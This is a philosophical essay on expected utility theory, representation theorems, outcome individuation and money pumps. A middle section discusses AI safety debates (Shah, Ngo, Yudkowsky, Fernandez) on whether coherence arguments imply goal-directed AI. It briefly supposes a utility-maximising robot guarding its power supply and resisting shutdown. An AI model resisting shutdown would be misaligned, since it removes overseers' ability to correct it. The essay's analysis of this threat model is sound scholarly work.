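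This became a dispute in ethics because of two theorems that the economist John Harsanyi published in the 1950s. Critics first acclaimed them as pathbreaking (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018), but Sen later attacked them as hardly relevant to social ethics. The Aggregation Theorem concerns rankings of lotteries over states of society, both by how good the lotteries are overall and by how good they are for each person. Suppose that all these rankings obey the expected utility axioms, and that a lottery at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Then a sum of the individuals' VNM utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking. Harsanyi took this to justify the utilitarian view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being.

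Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that VNM utility might not equal well-being. Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, and that we can compare the two scales and weight them equally (a separate difficulty for Harsanyi). One policy gives Ann a well-being of 1 and Bob 0, and another gives each of them 0.36. The first policy produces more total well-being (1 against 0.72), but the second produces a higher sum of VNM utilities (1.2 against 1). In this case, Harsanyi's sum gives extra weight to the worse off, which utilitarians reject.

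Harsanyi replied that if a society chooses policies by summing VNM utilities, refusing to call those utilities "welfare" only disguises its utilitarianism. He called Sen's proposal an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer the objection, since Sen wanted to know whether the utilities being summed were what utilitarians had meant by welfare. But Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that Harsanyi had a principled reason to miss the point, and suggests that he may have been an operationalist, who thinks a concept has definite content only if some procedure measures it. VNM utility meets this standard because it can be measured from choices under risk. Sen, however, was willing to rely on introspection. In a dialogue he wrote, a character whose welfare numbers have no link to observed behaviour says that they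 reflect "my views of the welfare levels and gaps".

Greaves accepts neither position. She tentatively holds that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer definitely to any one of several numerical measures that give the same ordering. Harsanyi was then free to make the word precise by choosing the VNM scale, and there was no other definite quantity for him to confuse it with. If she is right, Sen's objection fails, but so does any claim that the theorem was a discovery about how to measure well-being, because Harsanyi would have chosen a meaning for the word. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, though he did not think their proposal met the normative challenge.

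Neither reading of preference depends on how this dispute is resolved. Even on the mentalist reading, an agent's real inner preferences might satisfy the axioms while their strengths, if they have any, follow a different scale from the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

The VNM theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, so it assumes that the agent believes them. Savage's theorem instead derives a probability function from the agent's preferences, but this function is unique only under an assumption about utility.

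Imagine a farmer who faces two possible states, rain and drought, and values money as our earlier agent does. She would exchange a sure $40 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, or for one that pays $100 in a drought, and she is indifferent between all three. Savage's theorem gives her a probability of 0.5 for each state. Here is that description beside a rival:

| | Rain | Drought |
|---|---|---|
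| First description: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of $100 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second description: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of $100 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Probability × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second description multiplies every utility by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 in a drought. The sure $40, which originally had a utility of 0.5, now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.3125 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5, as before. Every other act also keeps its expected utility, because the new factors cancel the change in the probabilities. The farmer would therefore make the same choices whether she thinks rain and drought equally likely and values money the same in both, or is fairly confident of rain and values money four times as much in a drought, when her crops have failed.

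In general, we can replace the probabilities p(s) with any others q(s), as long as none is zero, if we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Savage's result excludes these rival descriptions only by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that his axioms don't imply this. They do require the farmer to rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather, which she does on both descriptions. The work concludes that even if a person's beliefs are a real psychological phenomenon with the structure of a probability measure, the claim that Savage's probabilities represent them is "untestable".

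Watching the farmer learn doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before a drought. Her probability of rain rises to 2/3 on the first description and to 8/9 on the second. Once we multiply by the utilities, rain counts for twice as much as drought on both descriptions, so they still imply the same choices. Paying her for an accurate prediction fails too, because the payment is itself a bet on the weather. We could ask her how likely rain is, and a mentalist can treat her answer as evidence, but that evidence isn't a choice among acts. The same problem limits what we can learn about an AI system's goals from its policy.

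### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Both descriptions of the farmer make her an expected utility maximiser with probabilistic beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that her preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected utility framework from the start.

Suppose an agent's confidence runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, and equals 9p + 1 wherever Savage would assign a probability p. For a fair coin, its confidence is 5.5 in heads and 5.5 in tails. These sum to 11, but its confidence that the coin will land one way or the other is 10, so its confidence isn't additive. Suppose the agent also weights each outcome's utility by (confidence − 1)/9. This weight equals p, so the agent chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. For example, if $100 has utility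 1 and $0 has utility 0, it values a coin flip for $100 at (5.5 − 1)/9 × 1 = 0.5.

This might be just the ordinary description in different units, like a temperature in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius, but that depends on what the numbers are supposed to describe. The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* argues that realists about belief need to explain when two representations mean the same thing. Without such an explanation, it is unclear what the probabilistic description itself means. Other rivals are harder to dismiss as a change of units. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, with certainty set at infinity. An impossible proposition gets −1, one with an even chance gets 0, and one with a 90% chance gets 8. The resulting numbers keep propositions in the same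 order of likelihood but violate every axiom of probability.

As Meacham and Weisberg present his view, Zynda responds that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits its preferences. An agent can then really think A more likely than B, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. You would hardly pause before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would think longer about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the gap in your confidence is large in the first case and small in the second.

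A behaviourist can recover some of these gaps. An agent who would accept a much smaller prize on A than on B shows, in its choices, that A counts for much more in its decisions. But the farmer's case is a problem for both sides. On one description she thinks rain and drought equally likely, and on the other she thinks rain more likely. If we allow utilities to vary with the state, the representations that fit her preferences differ even in how they order her beliefs.

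### Can representation theorems support decision theory?

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the theorems can neither define belief and utility nor show that we ought to maximise expected utility. They first point out that we could represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one. They then imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and believes that a certain course of action would put her there, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

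Some readers will doubt that such a mind is possible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who rules it out must defend an extra premise connecting preference with belief and desire.

Meacham and Weisberg don't think the theorem can be an empirically true description of people's minds. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could say that these shoppers get enough pleasure from a bargain to make both choices maximise their utility. But if utility includes the effect of every habit and impulse, it is only what remains of preference after we factor out belief, and saying that people maximise it explains nothing. A more cautious theorist might claim only that the theorem would describe people's minds if they obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that we have no evidence about such people, and that they could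 come to obey the axioms in many ways, some of which don't involve maximising expected utility.

Alternatively, a theorist can define an agent's beliefs and utilities as the numbers the theorem assigns. The numbers are then correct by definition, but people who break the axioms have no beliefs or utilities in this sense. Anyone who obeys the axioms maximises expected utility automatically, so nobody who has utilities could fail to follow the advice to maximise expected utility.

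The same gap appears in the argument that we *ought* to maximise expected utility. If our preferences ought to obey the axioms, it follows that we ought to be representable as expected utility maximisers, but not that we ought to be expected utility maximisers. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a glass of aged single malt has the highest expected utility by Jones's own beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He violates no axiom if his preferences match those of some puritanical expected utility maximiser.

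David Christensen tried to close the gap by proposing that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer staking a prize on B. Holmes in his altered state would probably break a norm like this. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that every function that orders propositions as p does, including their own 1/(1 − p) − 2, satisfies the norm equally well. The norm therefore can't show that degrees of belief should be probabilities.

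A defender might settle for the claim that we ought to act *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say that this concedes defeat, because it only repeats the starting assumption that we should obey the axioms.

Meacham and Weisberg throughout treat preferences as dispositions to act, but add that their criticisms apply in much the same way if preferences are mental states. That seems correct for utility and belief, because a mentalist who knows all of an agent's inner preferences still faces the farmer's two descriptions.

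### Interpretation and simplicity

For interpretivists, to have a belief or desire is to behave in a way that is best interpreted by ascribing it. They deny that beliefs and desires lie behind behaviour in the way the Holmes story suggests. Donald Davidson drew on Ramsey's work to argue that an interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes and wants. Part of his answer was that a good interpretation makes Karl's beliefs reasonable given his evidence. Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it has them.

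An interpretivist can ask what the blow to Holmes's head changed. If he speaks, feels and acts as he did before, nothing supports ascribing Moriarty's attitudes to him. If he now talks of harming Adler and is disappointed when she escapes, the best interpretation has to fit these facts as well as his preferences. This is a reasonable reply to the story, but it doesn't show that the representation theorem identifies what an agent believes and wants. The theorem selects the first description of the farmer, but an interpreter who knew that she had read a forecast giving an 80% chance of rain, and that her debts fall due in a drought, would favour the second.

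Another reply is to choose the simplest description. The farmer's first description needs one utility for each sum of money, and the second needs two. Probabilities also make a simpler rule than a confidence scale from which the agent must subtract 1. In ordinary science, simplicity is a reason to try one hypothesis before another, but new evidence can overturn the simpler hypothesis. If the farmer says money matters more to her in a drought, we should believe her and accept the extra utilities.

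Lewis later made the stronger claim that, other things equal, an interpretation is better if it ascribes contents built from more natural properties, meaning those that mark real similarities between things. Someone could extend this to degrees of belief by holding that probabilities are the natural quantity, so that an agent with suitable preferences has probabilities rather than the rival numbers. On this view, simplicity partly determines what the agent believes, as well as helping us find out. But anyone who holds it has to explain why a simple pattern in the farmer's choices should outweigh a complicated process in her head, if that process uses 0.8 and 0.2.

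### Starting from belief and desire

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the usual order by taking an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and using them to work out what it ought to prefer.

Easwaran starts from dominance, the principle that an agent ought to prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. Dominance leaves most pairs of acts unranked. For example, it doesn't rank an act that pays $10 if a Democrat wins the presidency and $30 otherwise against one that pays $20 either way. Easwaran therefore adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent between two acts. In one of these cases, the states where the first act is better have the same total probability as the states where the second is better, and the outcomes differ by the same amount in all of those states.

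Suppose the two election results are equally likely and utility increases linearly with money. The first act pays $10 more than the sure $20 in one state and $10 less in the other, so the agent ought to be indifferent between them. An act that pays $11 or $31, with an expected value of $21, dominates the first act, so the agent ought to prefer it to the sure $20. Easwaran proves that steps like these, given numerical probabilities and utilities, yield every preference that expected utility theory requires between acts of finite expected value on the same set of states. He also proves that they never require an agent to prefer both A to B and B to A, a form of consistency that representation theorems assume as an axiom.

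Easwaran's theory leaves some acts unranked but ranks others whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. He doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox approach. The disputable step is where equal gains and losses cancel, since a cautious person may care more about the loss. He suggests a modified theory could accommodate such people.

The step also requires differences in utility to be meaningful before the agent has ranked any gambles. Sen thought we could know such differences by introspection, but an operationalist would ask how to measure them. On Easwaran's theory, the earlier agent whose desires have strengths 0, 0.25 and 1 ought to prefer the coin flip to the $40, although its indifference between them violates none of the VNM axioms. So Easwaran's approach avoids inferring attitudes from choices, but we can use it to criticise an agent only if we have found out the agent's attitudes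 in some other way.

### A calculator and a table

Two imaginary systems choose between lotteries over $0, $40 and $100 in which every probability is a whole percentage. There are 5,151 such lotteries and 13,263,825 pairs of them. The first system stores the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three amounts. For each pair, it calculates both expected utilities and chooses the lottery with the larger one. The second system looks up its choice in a table, which an engineer filled in by copying the first system's choice for every pair. Both choose a 60% chance of $100 over a sure $40, and their choices from these pairs will never distinguish them.

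On the behavioural reading, the two systems have the same preferences and are equally rational. Each is rational because its millions of dispositions don't conflict with one another. The calculation explains how the first system came to have its dispositions, but doesn't make that system more rational.

A mentalist will want to know how each system produces its choices. Suppose the engineer changes the first system's stored utility for $40 from 0.5 to 0.7. The system now takes the $40 over the 60% chance, and its other choices adjust to match, so that together they still obey the axioms. If the engineer instead changes the table's entry for those two options, only that choice changes, and it now conflicts with the rest. In the first system, one state contributes to every choice that involves $40, as a real preference might. The mentalist can say that this system is rational because its choices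 follow from its valuations. The table's choices are coherent because they were copied from that system.

Mentalists can disagree about whether the table has preferences. Beck's functionalism allows that it does. On a stricter view it has none, so the axioms don't apply to it and it is neither rational nor irrational. Mentalists might also disagree about whether storing and averaging numbers amounts to *wanting* money.

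For people, Meacham and Weisberg could say that nobody had evidence about the minds of agents who obey the axioms. Here we can inspect how both systems work, and the theorem's utilities match numbers stored in only one of them. A third system could store 0, 0.25 and 1 and use the square-root procedure described earlier. It would make the same choices as the other two without maximising the expected value of its stored numbers.

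## Does expected utility theory rule out any behaviour?

The lookup table stopped matching an expected utility maximiser when the engineer changed one entry, and almost any other way of filling it in would also fail to match one. With 13,263,825 pairs of lotteries, there are 2 to the power of 13,263,825 possible tables, a number almost four million digits long. Suppose the maximiser is never indifferent between two different lotteries. Its ranking then depends only on how it orders $0, $40 and $100, and on the utility of the sum it ranks second, measured on a scale where the worst sum has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Because every probability is a whole percentage, changing that utility changes the ranking only when it crosses a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. There are 3,043 such fractions between 0 and 1, and they divide the scale into 3,044 intervals. The three sums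 can be ordered in six ways, so only 18,264 of the tables match an expected utility maximiser of this kind.

In this example, expected utility theory rules out nearly everything, but only because the outcomes are sums of money. If an outcome can be a whole history, including everything the agent did, the theory rules out no behaviour.

### A utility function for every policy

Any policy for choosing actions from the history so far maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to a history if the agent did what the policy says at every step, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always ends up with a history of utility 1, whatever chance events occur, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. The resulting ranking of lotteries over histories obeys the four axioms, because any ranking by expected utility does.

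For example, suppose a robot can twitch its left arm (L) or its right arm (R), and it twitches L and then R. The possible histories are LL, LR, RL and RR. If we give LR a utility of 1 and the others 0, the robot's behaviour maximises expected utility. If the robot instead picks its twitches at random, we can give all four histories a utility of 1. The robot then counts as indifferent between them, so its random choices also maximise expected utility.

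Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument was that a system much more intelligent than us would notice any inconsistency that we could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser for some utility function, including a robot that just twitches. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply and resist being switched off, but Shah's robot has no such aim. If it breaks down and stops twitching, the history with a utility of 1 is the one in which it broke down at that moment.

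The construction was not new. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which began a later exchange with Shah, points out that others had already observed that any behaviour fits some utility function. Shah credited the idea to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which had used it for a more hopeful purpose. Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems with a reward function learned from human feedback, and first had to show that a suitable function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If H isn't empty, a function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H will make an optimal system behave as intended. They then asked whether a real reward model could represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount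 of data.

Their version also avoids a flaw in Shah's utility function, which adds 1 for every step at which the agent follows the policy. Suppose the policy is for the agent to switch itself off at the third of a hundred steps. An agent that does so scores 3. One that stays on at the third step and follows the policy for the remaining 97 scores 99, so the policy doesn't maximise this utility function. The problem goes away if any history with a departure from the policy scores 0, or if every history has the same number of steps.

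The result is a bigger problem for the behavioural reading of preference than for the mentalist one. If having a preference is just behaving in a way that fits a ranking, then everything is VNM-rational, including the twitching robot. A mentalist can agree with Shah that the robot has no preferences, and add that fitting a utility function to its movements doesn't give it any. On this reading, the axioms can still rule out some agents that do have preferences.

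### Preferences at one time and behaviour over time

Money pumps usually involve outcomes such as having a slice of pizza or being in a city, rather than whole histories. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines whether restricting outcomes in this way saves Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. Yudkowsky meant that strong enough optimisation would remove any violation of the axioms that people could predict in advance.

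Ngo points out that the axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, and the axioms concern what the agent would choose before one of them happens. Once an outcome has happened, the agent's preferences over the others can change. For example, someone who has just won $1,000,000 will probably care less about other prizes. An agent can choose $40 over a coin flip for $100 on Monday, and the coin flip over $40 on Tuesday, without violating any axiom, because on Tuesday it already has the $40 from Monday.

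Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about behaviour that we observe over time. To apply the axioms to it, we have to decide what the outcomes are, and Ngo considers two possibilities:

- *World-states.* An outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and an agent is coherent if it always takes the action with the highest expected total value, counting the states it will reach if it continues to act in the best way.
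- *World-trajectories.* An outcome is a complete way for the universe to play out from beginning to end. An agent is coherent if some utility function over trajectories makes each of its choices the best available.

Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, leaving him $150 poorer. This is incoherent if outcomes are states and he could have stayed in any of the cities for free. At least one of the cities is at least as valuable as the other two. If he had stayed there, he would have been in a city at least as good at every later moment and would have saved the remaining fares, so paying to leave can't have been best.

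If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may prefer those in which he makes a round trip. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky can't have meant preferences over trajectories. But the coherence theorems don't require utilities to be assigned to states rather than trajectories, so anyone who expects advanced AI to care only about states needs a separate argument.

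Restricting outcomes to states also rules out some sensible goals. An author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a snapshot of the universe whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier years may be missing or forged. In an example that Shah gave Ngo, a musician wants to play the whole of a great song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who care about keeping moral rules or acting virtuously are better described as having preferences over trajectories, and that almost everyone cares about these things to some extent.

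The restriction also doesn't reliably rule out the traveller's behaviour. When he returns to San Francisco he is older and remembers the trip, so he isn't in quite the same state as when he left. A utility function can rank this new state above being in Berkeley with $50 more, rank that above being in San Jose with $100 more, and rank that above never having left. According to this utility function, each fare was worth paying.

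Ngo argues that excluding the traveller's memories from the state would make it incoherent to go from a good place to a bad one and back to gain information. Someone who walks to a shop to check when it closes, and then walks home, has gained something even if only her memory has changed. But if the state includes memories, every state the traveller reaches is new, so no series of choices can show that he is incoherent.

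In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that their preferences are inconsistent, although the second time they also have a memory of refusing. The axioms don't require us to ignore that memory. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but he still stood by the post's broad argument, which doesn't depend on the exact definitions. If we describe outcomes finely enough to allow for every sensible goal, we also allow for every other pattern of behaviour. If we describe them coarsely, we rely on a judgement that doesn't come from the axioms.

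### Which differences make different outcomes?

Philosophers had met the same problem in outcome individuation, which means deciding which differences between situations make them different outcomes. Sen's polite guest became consistent once we counted the medium apple as a different outcome when a larger one was left. James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), warned that such fine distinctions threaten to make the axioms trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. Her choices look cyclic, but she turned down Y at one time and took it at another, with a different alternative each time, so the two Ys might be different outcomes. If such differences count, no behaviour could show that her preferences were intransitive.

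In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome used this problem to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, whatever the preferences are for. If every difference can make a different outcome, coherence rules nothing out, so the Humean needs a rule about which differences count. Broome's answer was that two situations are different outcomes only if their difference could justify preferring one to the other. Under this rule, the traveller can defend his trip by saying that he enjoys the drive, but not by saying only that he would be in San Francisco for a second time. Rationality then requires him to be indifferent between some situations. This constrains what he prefers as well as how his preferences fit together, and moderate Humeans had denied that rationality constrains what people prefer.

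*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean by separating the axioms from the description of the problem. Standard decision theory assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. If the traveller cares about being in San Francisco for a second time, the Humean can include that in the outcome and accept his preferences. This seems a fair defence of Humeanism, but it doesn't support behaviourism. We have to know what is relevant to the traveller before we can ask whether his choices are coherent, and his choices alone don't show whether he cares about second visits or is confused.

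Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that the idea of choices being consistent in themselves is confused. The polite guest breaks the contraction condition, but his choices conflict only if we assume that he cares only about which apple he gets. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

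Broome still thinks that choices can violate the axioms once we have the right outcomes, whereas Sen denies that there is such a thing as purely internal consistency. The two views differ little in practice, because both require information besides the choices to judge a particular agent. That information needn't be about the agent's mind. An objective is usually an attitude of the agent, but a norm may belong to the host, to a profession, or to the engineer who wrote a system's specification. So even if Sen is right, it doesn't follow that preferences are mental states.

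### Including what the agent would have done

We might avoid triviality by looking at everything the agent would do, rather than at the one history we observe. If we see the traveller only once, we can explain his route by saying that he likes round trips. But that explanation looks wrong if we also know that he would refuse a free tour of the same three cities.

But Shah's construction already covers everything the agent would do, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which the traveller follows his policy, including those in which he refuses the tour.

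Choices between lotteries are a better test. The utility function we gave the twitching robot implies that it prefers a 60% chance of the history LR to a 50% chance. But the robot only twitches, so it has no disposition to choose either lottery. A behaviourist can therefore say that its movements fit a utility function without making it VNM-rational, because completeness requires a disposition towards every pair of lotteries. This is a good answer to the charge that everything satisfies the axioms, but people aren't disposed to choose between most lotteries over whole histories of the universe either, so hardly any agent would be VNM-rational by this standard.

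We could try to give the robot the missing dispositions by wiring its arms to two buttons, one for each lottery. Suppose it presses the button for the 50% chance. This contradicts the utility function only if we insist that the prizes are still just LL, LR, RL and RR, however the robot came to get them. Otherwise, we can count the button press as another action, which creates a longer history, and assign that history a utility of 1. In the lookup tables, the outcomes were fixed in this way, since $40 counted as the same outcome in every pair. Knowing what an agent would do makes a test more demanding only if something else fixes the outcomes.

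### Letting the observer choose the outcomes

An observer can fix the outcomes before looking at any behaviour. Economists do this when they apply Afriat's theorem, which can reject a record of purchases because they specify the goods in advance and assume that more of each is better. If we decide that only the traveller's city and his money matter, and that more money is better, his trip fails the test. Without the assumption about money, he could be indifferent between all the outcomes, and any trip would pass.

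This can support real predictions without any claim about the agent's mind. Suppose an engineer trains a delivery robot by scoring it on where its parcels end up and how much fuel it uses. Routes that go round in a circle will score badly, so training will tend to remove them, even though some utility function over trajectories favours them, because the engineer isn't using that function. Ngo proposed giving up formal coherence as a predictor of real-world behaviour, but this is too strong when we know what a selection process rewards. The prediction then comes from the engineer's scoring as much as from the axioms, since training would have produced circular routes if the engineer had rewarded them.

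It is harder to use the observer's list to criticise the agent. If the traveller fails the test, he isn't maximising a utility function that depends only on cities and money. But the polite guest fails the same kind of test with apples, and he isn't irrational. To call the traveller irrational, we have to add either that he cares about nothing but cities and money, or that nothing else could justify his trip. The first is a claim about his attitudes, and the second is the kind of norm Broome thought rationality must supply.

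### Preferring simple utility functions

Another approach is to accept that every behaviour fits some utility function and ask whether that function is useful. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that Shah's argument is sound, but proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser.

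"Best" can mean quickest for us. It is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what we would do if we wanted to win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict Shah's robot at least as well as a longer program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises a utility function.

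The special utility function also doesn't help us predict what the robot will do. A series of 20 twitches, each left or right, has 1,048,576 possible histories. To specify which one has a utility of 1, we have to list its 20 twitches, and then we no longer need the utility function. With a much simpler function, such as "the number of twitches", we would instead predict that the robot will protect its power supply. If we require the utility function to be simple, the claim that the robot maximises utility can therefore be false.

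Shah replied that if we use the proposal to argue that a system is dangerous, the same argument applies to harmless systems. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection applies if the best model is the one that is quickest for a particular person to use. The length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer, although it does depend on the programming language. Fernandez notes that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount, but that might be enough to reverse the result for a short record of behaviour.

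The appeal to simplicity doesn't reintroduce attitudes, so a behaviourist can consistently make it. But it changes the question from whether the agent obeys the axioms to how useful a certain model of the agent is. Usefulness comes in degrees, and an agent that sometimes violates the axioms, as people do, may be much easier to predict from its goals than one that never does. Shah accepted this shift because he had wanted people to base their arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness rather than utility maximisation. Simplicity is also a limited guide to an AI system's goals.

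### Asking what the agent cares about

The remaining option is to count outcomes as different only when they differ in something the agent cares about. If the traveller cares only about which city he is in and how much money he has, then San Francisco after the trip is the same outcome as San Francisco before it, except for the missing $150, and his choices are incoherent. If he also enjoys going round in circles, his choices are coherent. This is the most natural way to understand Yudkowsky's example, in which a customer is supposed to care about pizza toppings and pennies. Dreier proposed the same approach to keep the axioms from becoming trivial. We would ask people whether they were drawing the fine distinctions that would make their choices consistent, and if they weren't, we could conclude that their preferences are inconsistent.

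A behaviourist might try to describe what the agent cares about in terms of choice. On Thoma's account, for example, an option includes every feature that would change the agent's choice. The larger apple is such a feature for the guest, so his choices are consistent whatever his reasons. If we apply this rule without limit, any apparent inconsistency becomes evidence that the agent cared about some further feature. The rule is useful for describing people who choose consistently, but we can't use it to identify them.

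We also can't ask the guest to choose between the medium apple when it is the largest left and the medium apple when a larger one remains, because the two never appear on the same menu. Dreier calls such a preference impractical, because no choice could reveal it. If we let the guest choose between two dinners, one with a large apple in the bowl and one without, he would be getting a medium apple at a dinner he had picked for its apples, and he might care about that too.

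A mentalist can say that the guest either cares about the larger apple or doesn't, and that his choices, reports and other behaviour are evidence of which. The axioms then rule out some combinations of choices and concerns, but they don't rule out any choices on their own. This works only if caring about a difference is more than choosing differently because of it. On this approach, Shah's robot cares about nothing, so it has no ranking of outcomes for the axioms to constrain, and its twitching is neither coherent nor incoherent.

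## Can an agent whose preferences break the independence axiom still act without loss?

Suppose we settle which differences matter by stipulating that an agent cares only about how much money it ends up with. The axioms then rule out a pattern of preferences that many people have. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. It has four lotteries:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
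|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and $5 million is a much larger prize. But lotteries 1 and 2 differ in exactly the way 3 and 4 do, since the 89% column is the same within each pair. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers 1 to 2 to prefer 3 to 4. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring 1 to 2 implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring 4 to 3 implies that it is smaller.

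Savage reported having these preferences himself, and came to regard them as a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes Savage's analogy. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because the new total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different. He then reflects that if he already had the car he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and realises that he has made an error. This reflection shows the man that his preferences conflict, but he could also resolve the conflict by deciding that a radio is worth $93.85. Savage therefore needed some reason to trust the man's judgment about the radio alone over his judgment about the total price.

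### One decision in two stages

The usual defence of independence appeals to choices made in sequence. Suppose an agent has an 89% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, it chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the million gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. The agent prefers the gamble at that point, but if it reaches the choice, it prefers the certain million.

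An expected utility maximiser can't be in this position, because its comparison before the draw is the same as its later one with both sides multiplied by 0.11.

Now suppose that, before the draw, someone offers to bind the agent to the gamble for $1,000, payable whatever happens, and that $1,000 is too little to change any of the agent's preferences. There are three ways it might proceed:

- A *naive* agent picks the plan it likes best and doesn't ask whether it will stick to it. It refuses the offer, since it intends to gamble anyway, but takes the million if the 11% event occurs.
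- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choice. It sees that without the binding it would take the million, which leaves it with only an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million even after the fee, so it pays.
- A *resolute* agent refuses the offer and carries out its plan to gamble.

They end up with these amounts:

| Agent | No choice arises (89%) | The gamble wins (10%) | The gamble loses (1%) |
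|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sophisticated | −$1,000 | $4,999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Resolute | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

Only the sophisticated agent follows a dominated strategy. Whatever happens, it would have had $1,000 more if it had refused the binding and then gambled.

The naive agent loses only by the standard of its earlier preferences, because it ends up with a prospect that it ranked lower before the draw. It does better than the resolute agent when the gamble loses, so its strategy isn't dominated. But a different series of offers would make it lose money whatever happens. Suppose it starts with an 11% chance of $1 million and pays $1,000 to exchange this for a 10% chance of $5 million, intending to keep it. If the 11% event occurs, it pays another $1,000 to change back to the certain million. It ends up $2,000 poorer than if it had never traded, or $1,000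 poorer if the event doesn't occur. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and refuse the first exchange.

The resolute agent gets the prospect it preferred before the draw, and no other plan was certain to leave it better off. But at the later choice, it gives up $1 million for a gamble that it then considers worse, with a 1 in 11 chance of paying nothing.

### Turning the loss into an argument

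The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses the sophisticated agent's loss to defend independence. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson holds that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows in advance every offer it will face, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The sophisticated agent meets this condition because it knows the whole decision tree, yet it still pays for something it could have had for free.

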